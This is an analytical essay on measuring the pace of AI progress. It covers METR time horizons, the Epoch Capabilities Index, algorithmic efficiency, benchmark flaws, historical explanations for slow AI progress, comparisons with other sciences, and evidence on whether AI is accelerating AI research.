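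A larger problem is that METR is running out of tasks that models fail. It needs results from tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which success drops to half, and the January suite had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The 50% point for Mythos Preview lies near or beyond the longest tasks, where there is almost no data, so METR warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated" within weeks of its expansion.

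Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite still has plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95% success. He is right about 80%, because Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. Very high success rates are harder to measure, because METR would need many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

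In November 2026, METR published results on newer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks where a program can check the answer, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. They still rated some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

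### Which parts of the horizon trend hold up

The doubling time is much more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by reworking the human times in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when he assumed a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

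He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate.

Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may also not make it harder for a machine by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for them than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

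Adjusting for difficulty would make the recent acceleration look larger. The tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months and was almost all across the easy stretch, while the eighteenfold rise from o1 to Opus 4.6 took 14 months and was across the harder one.

Witkin rejects the whole exercise in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the human testers were too few and too unrepresentative, and that the tasks leave out most of what makes work hard, such as dealing with other people, sharing scarce resources and facing the consequences of mistakes. These are strong reasons not to read "16 hours" as two days of an employee's work, but weaker objections to the trend, because METR gave old and new models the same kinds of task.

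### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more than software. Epoch AI collects scores from dozens of benchmarks and assumes that each score depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope a:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores together. Suppose model A gets 60% on an easy test and model B gets 90%. On a hard test, B gets 10% and model C gets 50%. A and C never took the same test, but B took both, so all three can go on one scale. Epoch AI can therefore continue the index after older benchmarks stop being useful by adding harder ones, as long as some models have taken both the old and the new. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

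GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Its September 2026 update found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has continued across the industry without accelerating much more. Anthropic may be an exception. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports a METR assessment that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on the company's own version of the index.

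The index and the time horizons agree fairly well. Naam reports that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven or eight months, and 15 points a year means a doubling every four months. The two series share many models and both rely on tasks a computer can mark, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

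Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that benchmarks can rank models, but nothing shows that the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large as the step from 150 to 160. The steps count as equal only because the ECI's logistic formula defines them that way. Another formula that kept every model in the same order could turn the break in 2024 into a steady rise. The finding that progress nearly doubled in speed therefore depends on accepting the ECI's scale, though the time-horizon series, which has its own units, shows a similar break.

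### A measure that hardly moved for three years

In November 2026 OpenAI published a very different series. Before a language model learns to follow instructions or reason at length, it learns to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. Its perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

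In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads the published graph as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew from about four minutes to about six hours. Nearly all of that growth must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, chiefly training models to reason. Perplexity improved substantially from GPT-5.3 onwards.

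Anyone who tracked only perplexity would have concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had stopped making progress. The series also has technical weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text, which affects the figures, and it admits that its sample of unseen text was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact. Even so, one measure can stay flat for a long time while another grows very fast.

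### Getting the same result with less computation

Laboratories can improve a model by using more computation or by finding better methods. Researchers measure algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods, by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result.

Grace's 2013 study of six domains found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as faster hardware. Go programs gained about one stone of handicap a year for three decades. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Some programs for scheduling and similar optimisation problems doubled in speed every year, though people had drawn attention to them because they had improved so much.

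The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI. They found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used the ECI's method and estimated somewhat faster progress.

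In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech investigated where the savings came from. The earlier work implied a 22,000-fold saving in compute over the eleven years. They trained small models with and without the period's main inventions and could account for less than a tenfold saving. According to the literature, inventions they had not tested added less than another factor of ten, so most of the 22,000-fold saving remained unexplained.

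Most of the missing part came from the transformer, which replaced an older network design, the LSTM, after 2017. Its advantage grows with the size of the model. Suppose a new method halves the computation needed for a small model, and this saving doubles whenever the computation grows tenfold. At a million times the scale, the method reduces the computation needed by a factor of 128, without any further invention. Allowing for this effect, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold saving, or about 2.2-fold a year. For small models, the saving was under 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year.

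In 2026 Mertens and colleagues, also at MIT FutureTech, compared 809 models from 2022 to 2025. At the frontier, training computation explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they used computation.

A public contest provides a cleaner measurement, though only for one small model. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the training time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain in about two years. That is five- to sixfold a year, much faster than Gundlach and colleagues found for small models. However, the contestants all worked towards the same target,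 and some gains came from fitting the program to particular chips, which may not help with anything else.

These estimates range from about 1.5-fold to more than 5-fold a year. Over ten years, the low rate compounds to a saving of about 60-fold and the high one to about ten million-fold. Any single rate quoted for algorithmic progress should therefore come with the model size and kind of task it applies to.

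### How often technologies jump

The speedrun's 33-fold gain came in 82 steps averaging about 4% each. Most measured technologies also improve in many small steps, but there are exceptions. In a study finished in 2020, AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends for discontinuities, which it defined as jumps worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. It found ten that were clearly worth more than a hundred years, and dozens that were smaller or less certain.

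Four of the ten big jumps involved crossing the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the intercontinental missile. In each case a new method replaced an old one entirely. Gradual improvements to ships, for example, could not have produced the telegraph. The other six jumps included the atomic bomb and the discovery in 1987 of a material that loses its electrical resistance at 93 degrees above absolute zero, a far higher temperature than for earlier materials.

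The study makes big jumps look more common than they are, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends from suggested examples of sudden change. Even in this sample, most trends had no hundred-year jump, though many covered several decades or centuries. Someone forecasting AI over the next ten years should therefore give a large jump in any particular measure a small but not negligible probability.

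AI's record so far fits this. Chess had no such jumps, and AI Impacts found that AlexNet's 2012 result represented less than ten years of progress in image recognition, although the comparison covered only two years of earlier contests. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that put Opus 4.6 about five months ahead of the trend.

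But measuring jumps in years of progress can be misleading in a fast field. If the horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress would take a model from a horizon of four minutes to one of almost five working years. A sudden jump worth two years of progress would fall far short of AI Impacts' threshold but would still make the horizon about eleven times as long.

### How steady progress can look like a leap

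All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden, as match results did in chess. An example would be a 20-step task in which a single mistake ruins the result, attempted each year by a model that makes half as many mistakes as the previous year's.

| Year | Chance of a mistake per step | Success on the 20-step task | Number of steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 3 |
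| 2 | 10% | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | 5% | 36% | 14 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% | 27 |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% | 55 |

The model improved by the same proportion every year, but on the 20-step task it went from almost never right in the first year to usually right in the fourth. The last column, which works like a time horizon, doubles each year. This steady growth is one reason to prefer horizons to percentages for following a trend.

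In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found this effect in real results. They examined reported cases of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. In one large collection, more than 92% of these cases involved one of two strict measures, one of which required the whole answer to match exactly. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden rise became a smooth one. Partial credit isn't always the better measure, though, because some tasks, such as adding up a bank's accounts, need an exact answer.

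### Broken tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs from public software projects, using hidden tests to check each fix. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified because many of the original problems were defective. Programmers checked 1,699 of them, and OpenAI discarded 68% for vague instructions, unfair tests or other flaws.

Some of the 500 verified problems were still defective. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, so a flawless programmer might have scored only 84%.

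The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. The projects are public, so both the faults and their repairs are on the internet. A score well above 84% would be suspicious, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass even an unfair test.

Researchers can check for memorisation by writing a new test of equal difficulty. Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the most capable ones showed little or no drop. Memorisation had therefore inflated some models' scores but did not account for much of the most capable models' progress. METR keeps some of its tasks private to limit memorisation.

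### The gap between tests and work

A fix can pass every test and still be unacceptable, for example because it ignores the project's conventions or makes the code hard to maintain. Project maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real software tasks. It passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but reviewers would not have accepted any of its work without changes.

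AI laboratories have begun publishing results from their own internal work. The November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In both groups the odds of success roughly tripled in seven months, so agents have improved quickly on real research tasks as well as on benchmarks.

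These time horizons are much shorter than METR's, however. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, while METR had put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring. The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

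The horizon can be much shorter at 80% success than at 50% because the odds of success fall slowly as tasks get longer. In October, doubling the length of a task at OpenAI cut the odds of success by only about a third, from 0.85 to 0.54. Raising the odds from even to four to one, or 80% success, therefore takes about three halvings of task length, which shortens a horizon of two and a quarter hours to about 17 minutes.

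Part of the remaining gap arises because METR counts the hours that people new to a project need. Naam notes that someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, only about a threefold gap remains at OpenAI, which messier goals and stricter standards could easily explain.

OpenAI's averages also cover kinds of work with very different success rates. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models efficiently. If researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, the average will understate how much the agents have improved. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same, but those tasks eventually become too easy.

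## Why hard AI problems took long, and whether other sciences are faster

Lighthill (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, did much to give AI its reputation for slowness, but he did not think the whole field unusually slow. He divided it into automation, computer models of the brain, and a bridge between them that consisted mainly of building robots. He found the mixture of success and disappointment in the first two areas "perhaps, typical of scientific research as a whole", and only the third seemed to him worse. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, rejected most of the report but also rated the field's progress as moderate, perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical ones. Neither man gave figures to support his comparison.

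Researchers have offered several explanations for why AI's goals took so long to reach. A good explanation should also fit the goals that machines reached quickly, and most of these fit them poorly.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so our brains have evolved elaborate machinery for both, which works without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old and feels difficult because we are not very good at it. Anyone who judges how hard a problem is for a computer by how much effort it takes a person will therefore expect chess to be hard and sight to be easy.

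Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but matched people at picking out the cats only in the 2010s. Erdil claims only that difficulty for people is at best a poor guide to difficulty for machines, which is a weaker claim than Moravec's.

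No one has properly tested the stronger claim, that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Arvind Narayanan makes this objection in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Some tasks, such as judging how bright an image is, are easy for both people and machines, and researchers find them dull. Others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both, and researchers make so little progress on them that they seldom come up. Suppose there are 100 tasks for each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so that human difficulty is unrelated to machine difficulty. If researchers remember every task that is easy for one and hard for the other, but only a tenth of the rest, the remembered tasks will show a correlation of about −0.8 between human and machine difficulty.

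Vision is also a counter-example. It was a standard illustration of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Someone who relied on the paradox in 2010 would have expected that progress to take a long time. Conversation is another counter-example, since small children can do it and it was supposed to be hard for machines. The paradox still describes robots fairly well, but Narayanan warns that this is no reason to expect robotics to stay hard.

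### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out a different cause, how quickly possibilities multiply. If every step offers 30 choices, there are 30ⁿ sequences of n steps. A program that checks all of them gets only two steps further on a computer 900 times as fast. He wrote that this growth had quickly cancelled out the benefits of better computers in theorem proving. He also thought a machine could learn to recognise words spoken by more and more people only if its vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits.

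McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that they normally used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. The explosion makes it impossible to check every possibility, but it doesn't limit how good a heuristic can be.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, was very good at choosing which positions to examine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it beat the chess program Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions and shogi, or Japanese chess, about 10⁷¹, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), yet AlphaZero took four hours of training to overtake Stockfish and less than two to overtake the leading shogi program.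 The shogi program may have been a weaker opponent, but a space 10²⁴ times as large didn't make the problem hopeless. However, AlphaZero needed 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games, and no laboratory in 1973 could have bought anything comparable.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, thought that researchers kept assuming an early success had taken them a known fraction of the way to human intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

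In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) found the same reasoning in the reception of Deep Blue, Watson (IBM's quiz-playing program) and GPT-3 (an early OpenAI language model). Like Dreyfus, she thought the overlooked obstacle was common sense. She also blamed the names researchers give their tests. For instance, GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, so a high score sounds like proof that a program understands language.

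This explains people's disappointment better than it explains why the work took long. GPT-3 has also become an awkward example. Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected, but about a year and a half later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a descendant of GPT-3. GPT-3 was real progress towards conversation. It is still disputed whether it was also a step towards general intelligence, so Mitchell may yet be right about that.

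The fallacy is a useful warning against extrapolating from one success, but a forecaster can't use it to identify which successes lead nowhere. Critics have also guessed badly. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough for table tennis. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, though it lost every match against advanced players.

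### Too little computing power, or the wrong kind

Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. As computers became cheaper, simpler programs that relied on search and learning overtook those programs. He finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. On this account, progress took decades because it depended on better computers, which most researchers didn't realize.

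Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that the kind of machine mattered as well as its speed. Her title refers to ideas that succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. But ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one after another, while a neural network needs huge numbers of multiplications that can run at the same time. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, happened to suit this work. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same problem with two cores and four graphics chips.

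Computing power best explains the timing of the 2012 breakthroughs, but it wasn't sufficient. AlexNet also needed a very large collection of labelled photographs, and much of the later saving in computation came from the invention of the transformer. Driverless cars are harder for Sutton's account to explain, because their developers had plenty of computing power throughout the 2010s and still needed years to make failures rare enough.

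Hooker's argument also applies today, because companies design chips around current neural networks. She describes capsule networks, a different design for image recognition, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised ones. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which generates text without using the standard design. The chips that speed up the main line of research may be delaying a better approach, and it would be hard to find out whether they are.

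### Weak theory

McCarthy complained that much AI research suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease. Researchers would get a computer to do something new and publish a paper announcing it, often without coherently explaining how it worked. A newsletter printed the scores of computer chess tournaments but didn't explain why a program had missed the right move, so other programmers could learn little from its defeat. Mitchell quotes two researchers who compared the field to alchemy, Terry Winograd in 1977 and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft forty years later.

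However, progress accelerated while the theory was still weak, which suggests that weak theory was not the main obstacle. By the time Horvitz spoke, speech recognition was improving faster than it had for decades, and language models were about to do the same. Other technologies have also advanced before the theory behind them was developed. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the science of thermodynamics in 1824.

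McCarthy himself believed, on theoretical grounds, that master-level chess would probably require programs that could represent general patterns on the board, but programs first reached that level through faster search. He had also bet £250 that programs would be much stronger by 1978 than they were. A good theory might have prevented both errors by showing which methods would keep improving and how fast. The lack of one probably harmed forecasts more than it harmed the research.

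### The cost of reliability

A machine that rarely fails at any single step can still often fail at a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, the machine completes a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
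| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The first row describes many impressive demonstrations. The system would almost never finish a 1,000-step job, but it gets through ten steps nine times out of ten, so an audience could easily conclude that it is almost ready for use. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on automated driving, said in 2025 that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. By that rule, going from 99% to 99.99% takes as long as getting to 99% did. Driverless cars fit this rule very well.

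Aircraft are a counter-example. Lighthill noted that a British company had already used conventional engineering to build an automatic landing system that outperformed human pilots. Regulators had demanded a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy replied that the system had radio signals to guide it and a straight, clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would be harder. Extreme reliability is much easier to achieve when engineers control the surroundings, which is partly why Waymo began in a few suburbs of Phoenix.

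The formula also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. Suppose a program makes an error on one step in 1,000 but corrects nine out of ten of its errors. Then only one step in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of finishing the 1,000-step task rises from 37% to 90%. People rely on correcting errors all the time. Hardly anyone could write a thousand lines of code without a mistake, but programmers can run the code and fix what breaks.

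### How long other sciences take

These explanations are fully needed only if AI was slower than comparable fields. The table shows how many years passed between stating a goal and achieving it for two AI problems and three problems in other fields.

| Goal | Stated | Reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | 1958 | 1997 | 39 |
| Match people on the Winograd test (approximately) | 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
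| Predict a protein's shape from its sequence | 1972 | 2020 | 48 |
| Get more energy from fusion than the fuel receives | 1955 | 2022 | 67 |
| Prove that four colours suffice for any map | 1852 | 1976 | 124 |

Fusion has a history of failed forecasts much like AI's. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that researchers would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule, and the fusion reaction released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power station is still a long way off.

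Fusion research advanced quickly until the late 1990s. Physicists measure its progress by multiplying the density of the hot fuel, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. This product rose roughly ten-thousand-fold from the late 1960s to the late 1990s, doubling about every two years. The best results from magnetic machines then stood for more than two decades, while the international project ITER designed and began building a much larger machine. In 2024 ITER's managers postponed its main fusion experiments to 2039. AI researchers can often test an idea in days on existing chips, a large advantage over physicists who have to wait thirty years for a machine.

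Protein structure is a less straightforward comparison. Christian Anfinsen had shown that the sequence of a protein's building blocks determines the shape it folds into, and in his 1972 Nobel lecture he looked forward to predicting the shape from the sequence. Cyrus Levinthal had estimated that a typical protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, so AI isn't the only field with a combinatorial explosion. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures roughly how much of the protein is in the right place. The best score on the hardest proteins was about 40 in 2016, a little under 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020.

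DeepMind's AlphaFold programs achieved the 2018 and 2020 scores, so the rapid final progress on protein structure prediction was also a success for AI and can't show that biology moves faster. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent decades determining. It predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds into it, so it left part of the original problem open.

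Mathematics is slower still, at least for its famous problems. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, if it had been settled, when. The data, including the conjectures still open, fitted a curve with a half-life of about 117 years. At that rate, mathematicians settle about 6% of open conjectures in a decade. But many conjectures are famous because they stayed open so long. One proved within a month of being proposed will probably never have a Wikipedia page, so the sample is biased towards slow ones. AI's list of hard problems has the same bias, and nobody knows which list is more affected.

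Elapsed time therefore doesn't support the claim that AI is slower than other sciences. It only weakly supports the claim that AI is faster, because the goals aren't equally ambitious. If researchers in 1958 had aimed for household robots instead of champion chess, AI's entry in the table would still be open.

### How much effort each gain takes

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb made the best-known attempt to measure progress per unit of effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as a rate of growth divided by the number of researchers who produce it:

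research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimated the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the time of the study this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, it has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

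AI seems to follow the same pattern. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Until April of that year, the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year. Together, these figures mean each additional point took about 20% more computation than the one before. Progress looked steady because laboratories kept using more computation. Since then the annual gain has nearly doubled, but laboratories now publish less about how much computation they use, so it is hard to know whether they are making more progress with a given amount or just using more.

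This method can show that progress within a field is taking more research effort, but it can't rank the sciences by productivity or show that AI researchers achieve more or less than plant breeders. The results depend on how progress is counted. Bloom and his colleagues count every doubling of the transistors on a chip as the same amount of progress. But each doubling adds as many transistors as the chip already had, so by a count of transistors added, chip researchers have become vastly more productive. Both ways of counting are legitimate. There is also no common unit for comparing a point on Epoch AI's index with a 1% rise in the maize harvest.

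### What citations can show

Citations are convenient for comparing sciences because they are available for every science in the same form. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects and found that as a field grows, its new papers increasingly cite the same established ones. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers in a crowded field can't read everything, so they rely on well-known works, which makes it harder for new ideas to get attention.

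That may well be happening in AI, where the literature has grown enormously. But AI systems improved fastest while the field was becoming crowded. Thousands of papers citing the transformer may look like stagnation in citation data, even if together they make the transformer far more useful.

A more famous study tried to measure how far new work displaces old. Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with this index:

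CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes its predecessors unnecessary scores close to 1, and one that draws attention back to them scores close to −1. The average score in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010.

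In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to papers whose references are missing from the database. Without references, B and R must both be zero, so a paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anybody cites it. These gaps are more common in older records, which makes old papers look more disruptive than they were. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a substantial decline remains after removing these papers, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Even a large decline would only show that scientists cite differently, and nobody has shown how a fall of 0.1 in the index relates to any loss of discoveries.

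### AI before and after 2012, and since 2024

Before about 2012, AI progressed slowly, with modest but real gains each year in areas such as chess and speech recognition. The field was small and its computers were weak, so its progress per unit of effort may have been quite good, but nobody has measured it well enough to say.

Between 2012 and 2023, researchers reached some goals within a decade of setting them. Algorithms improved rapidly, and effort also grew very quickly. Since 2024, models have mastered some tests that experts designed to stay difficult in barely a year, and METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months. Few measures in other sciences have improved at that rate. The claim that AI advances more slowly than other sciences is now wrong about measured gains per year, but it may still be right about particular goals, such as a robot that can clean any house, which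 researchers have wanted for decades and don't have.

### Whether new obstacles lie ahead

Yann LeCun expects progress in language models to stall, and his best argument is that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her eyes have sent her brain about 10¹⁴ bytes, at roughly two megabytes a second. The largest language models train on a similar amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Yet the child understands how objects move and fall, and a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. LeCun concludes that machines will have to learn by predicting what happens in the world.

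One reply is that bytes are a poor measure of information. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly identical to what reached it a moment earlier, and children born blind learn to talk and reason well. LeCun has also argued that errors must accumulate as a model writes, by the same arithmetic as in the reliability table. That argument was stronger when models could not go back and correct themselves, and it is hard to reconcile with programs now completing many software tasks that take people half a day. His case is much stronger for physical work, because there is no collection of recorded hand movements comparable to the internet's text for models to learn from.

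Narayanan expects a different obstacle, which is the lack of prompt, accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but it's not possible to get feedback like that on millions of legal arguments. He adds that in medicine, a machine is limited by what people have discovered so far. His view fits METR's latest results, in which models did worse on tasks that need judgment.

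However, METR also found models improving at some of those tasks. Past confident claims about what AI could not do give some further reason to doubt the argument. Lighthill thought that the recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques. Still, such problems were not all solved at the same speed, and some took decades. Narayanan himself accepts that a breakthrough in reasoning could come tomorrow. His argument would look much weaker if models began to improve as quickly at legal advice as they have at mathematics, but so far nobody has a good enough measure of legal advice to tell.

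## Whether AI is now speeding up AI research

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, now hand much of their programming to AI. If that makes their researchers faster, better models will arrive sooner and may speed up the researchers further. AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a rise in the pace of AI progress that comes from AI systems helping with the research. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require comparing the same laboratory over the same year with and without AI. The evidence about laboratories is poorly controlled, unlike the best evidence about ordinary programmers.

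### Trials with programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It involved 16 developers and 246 tasks from software projects the developers had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

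AI increased the time the developers took by 19%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The slowdown in METR's trial applies to people who knew their projects very well and used tools that are now old. An earlier trial of 96 Google engineers, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), found that they completed the same assigned task about 21% faster with AI. AI may help more with an assigned task than with a project someone knows very well. The more lasting result of METR's trial is that experienced people could not tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

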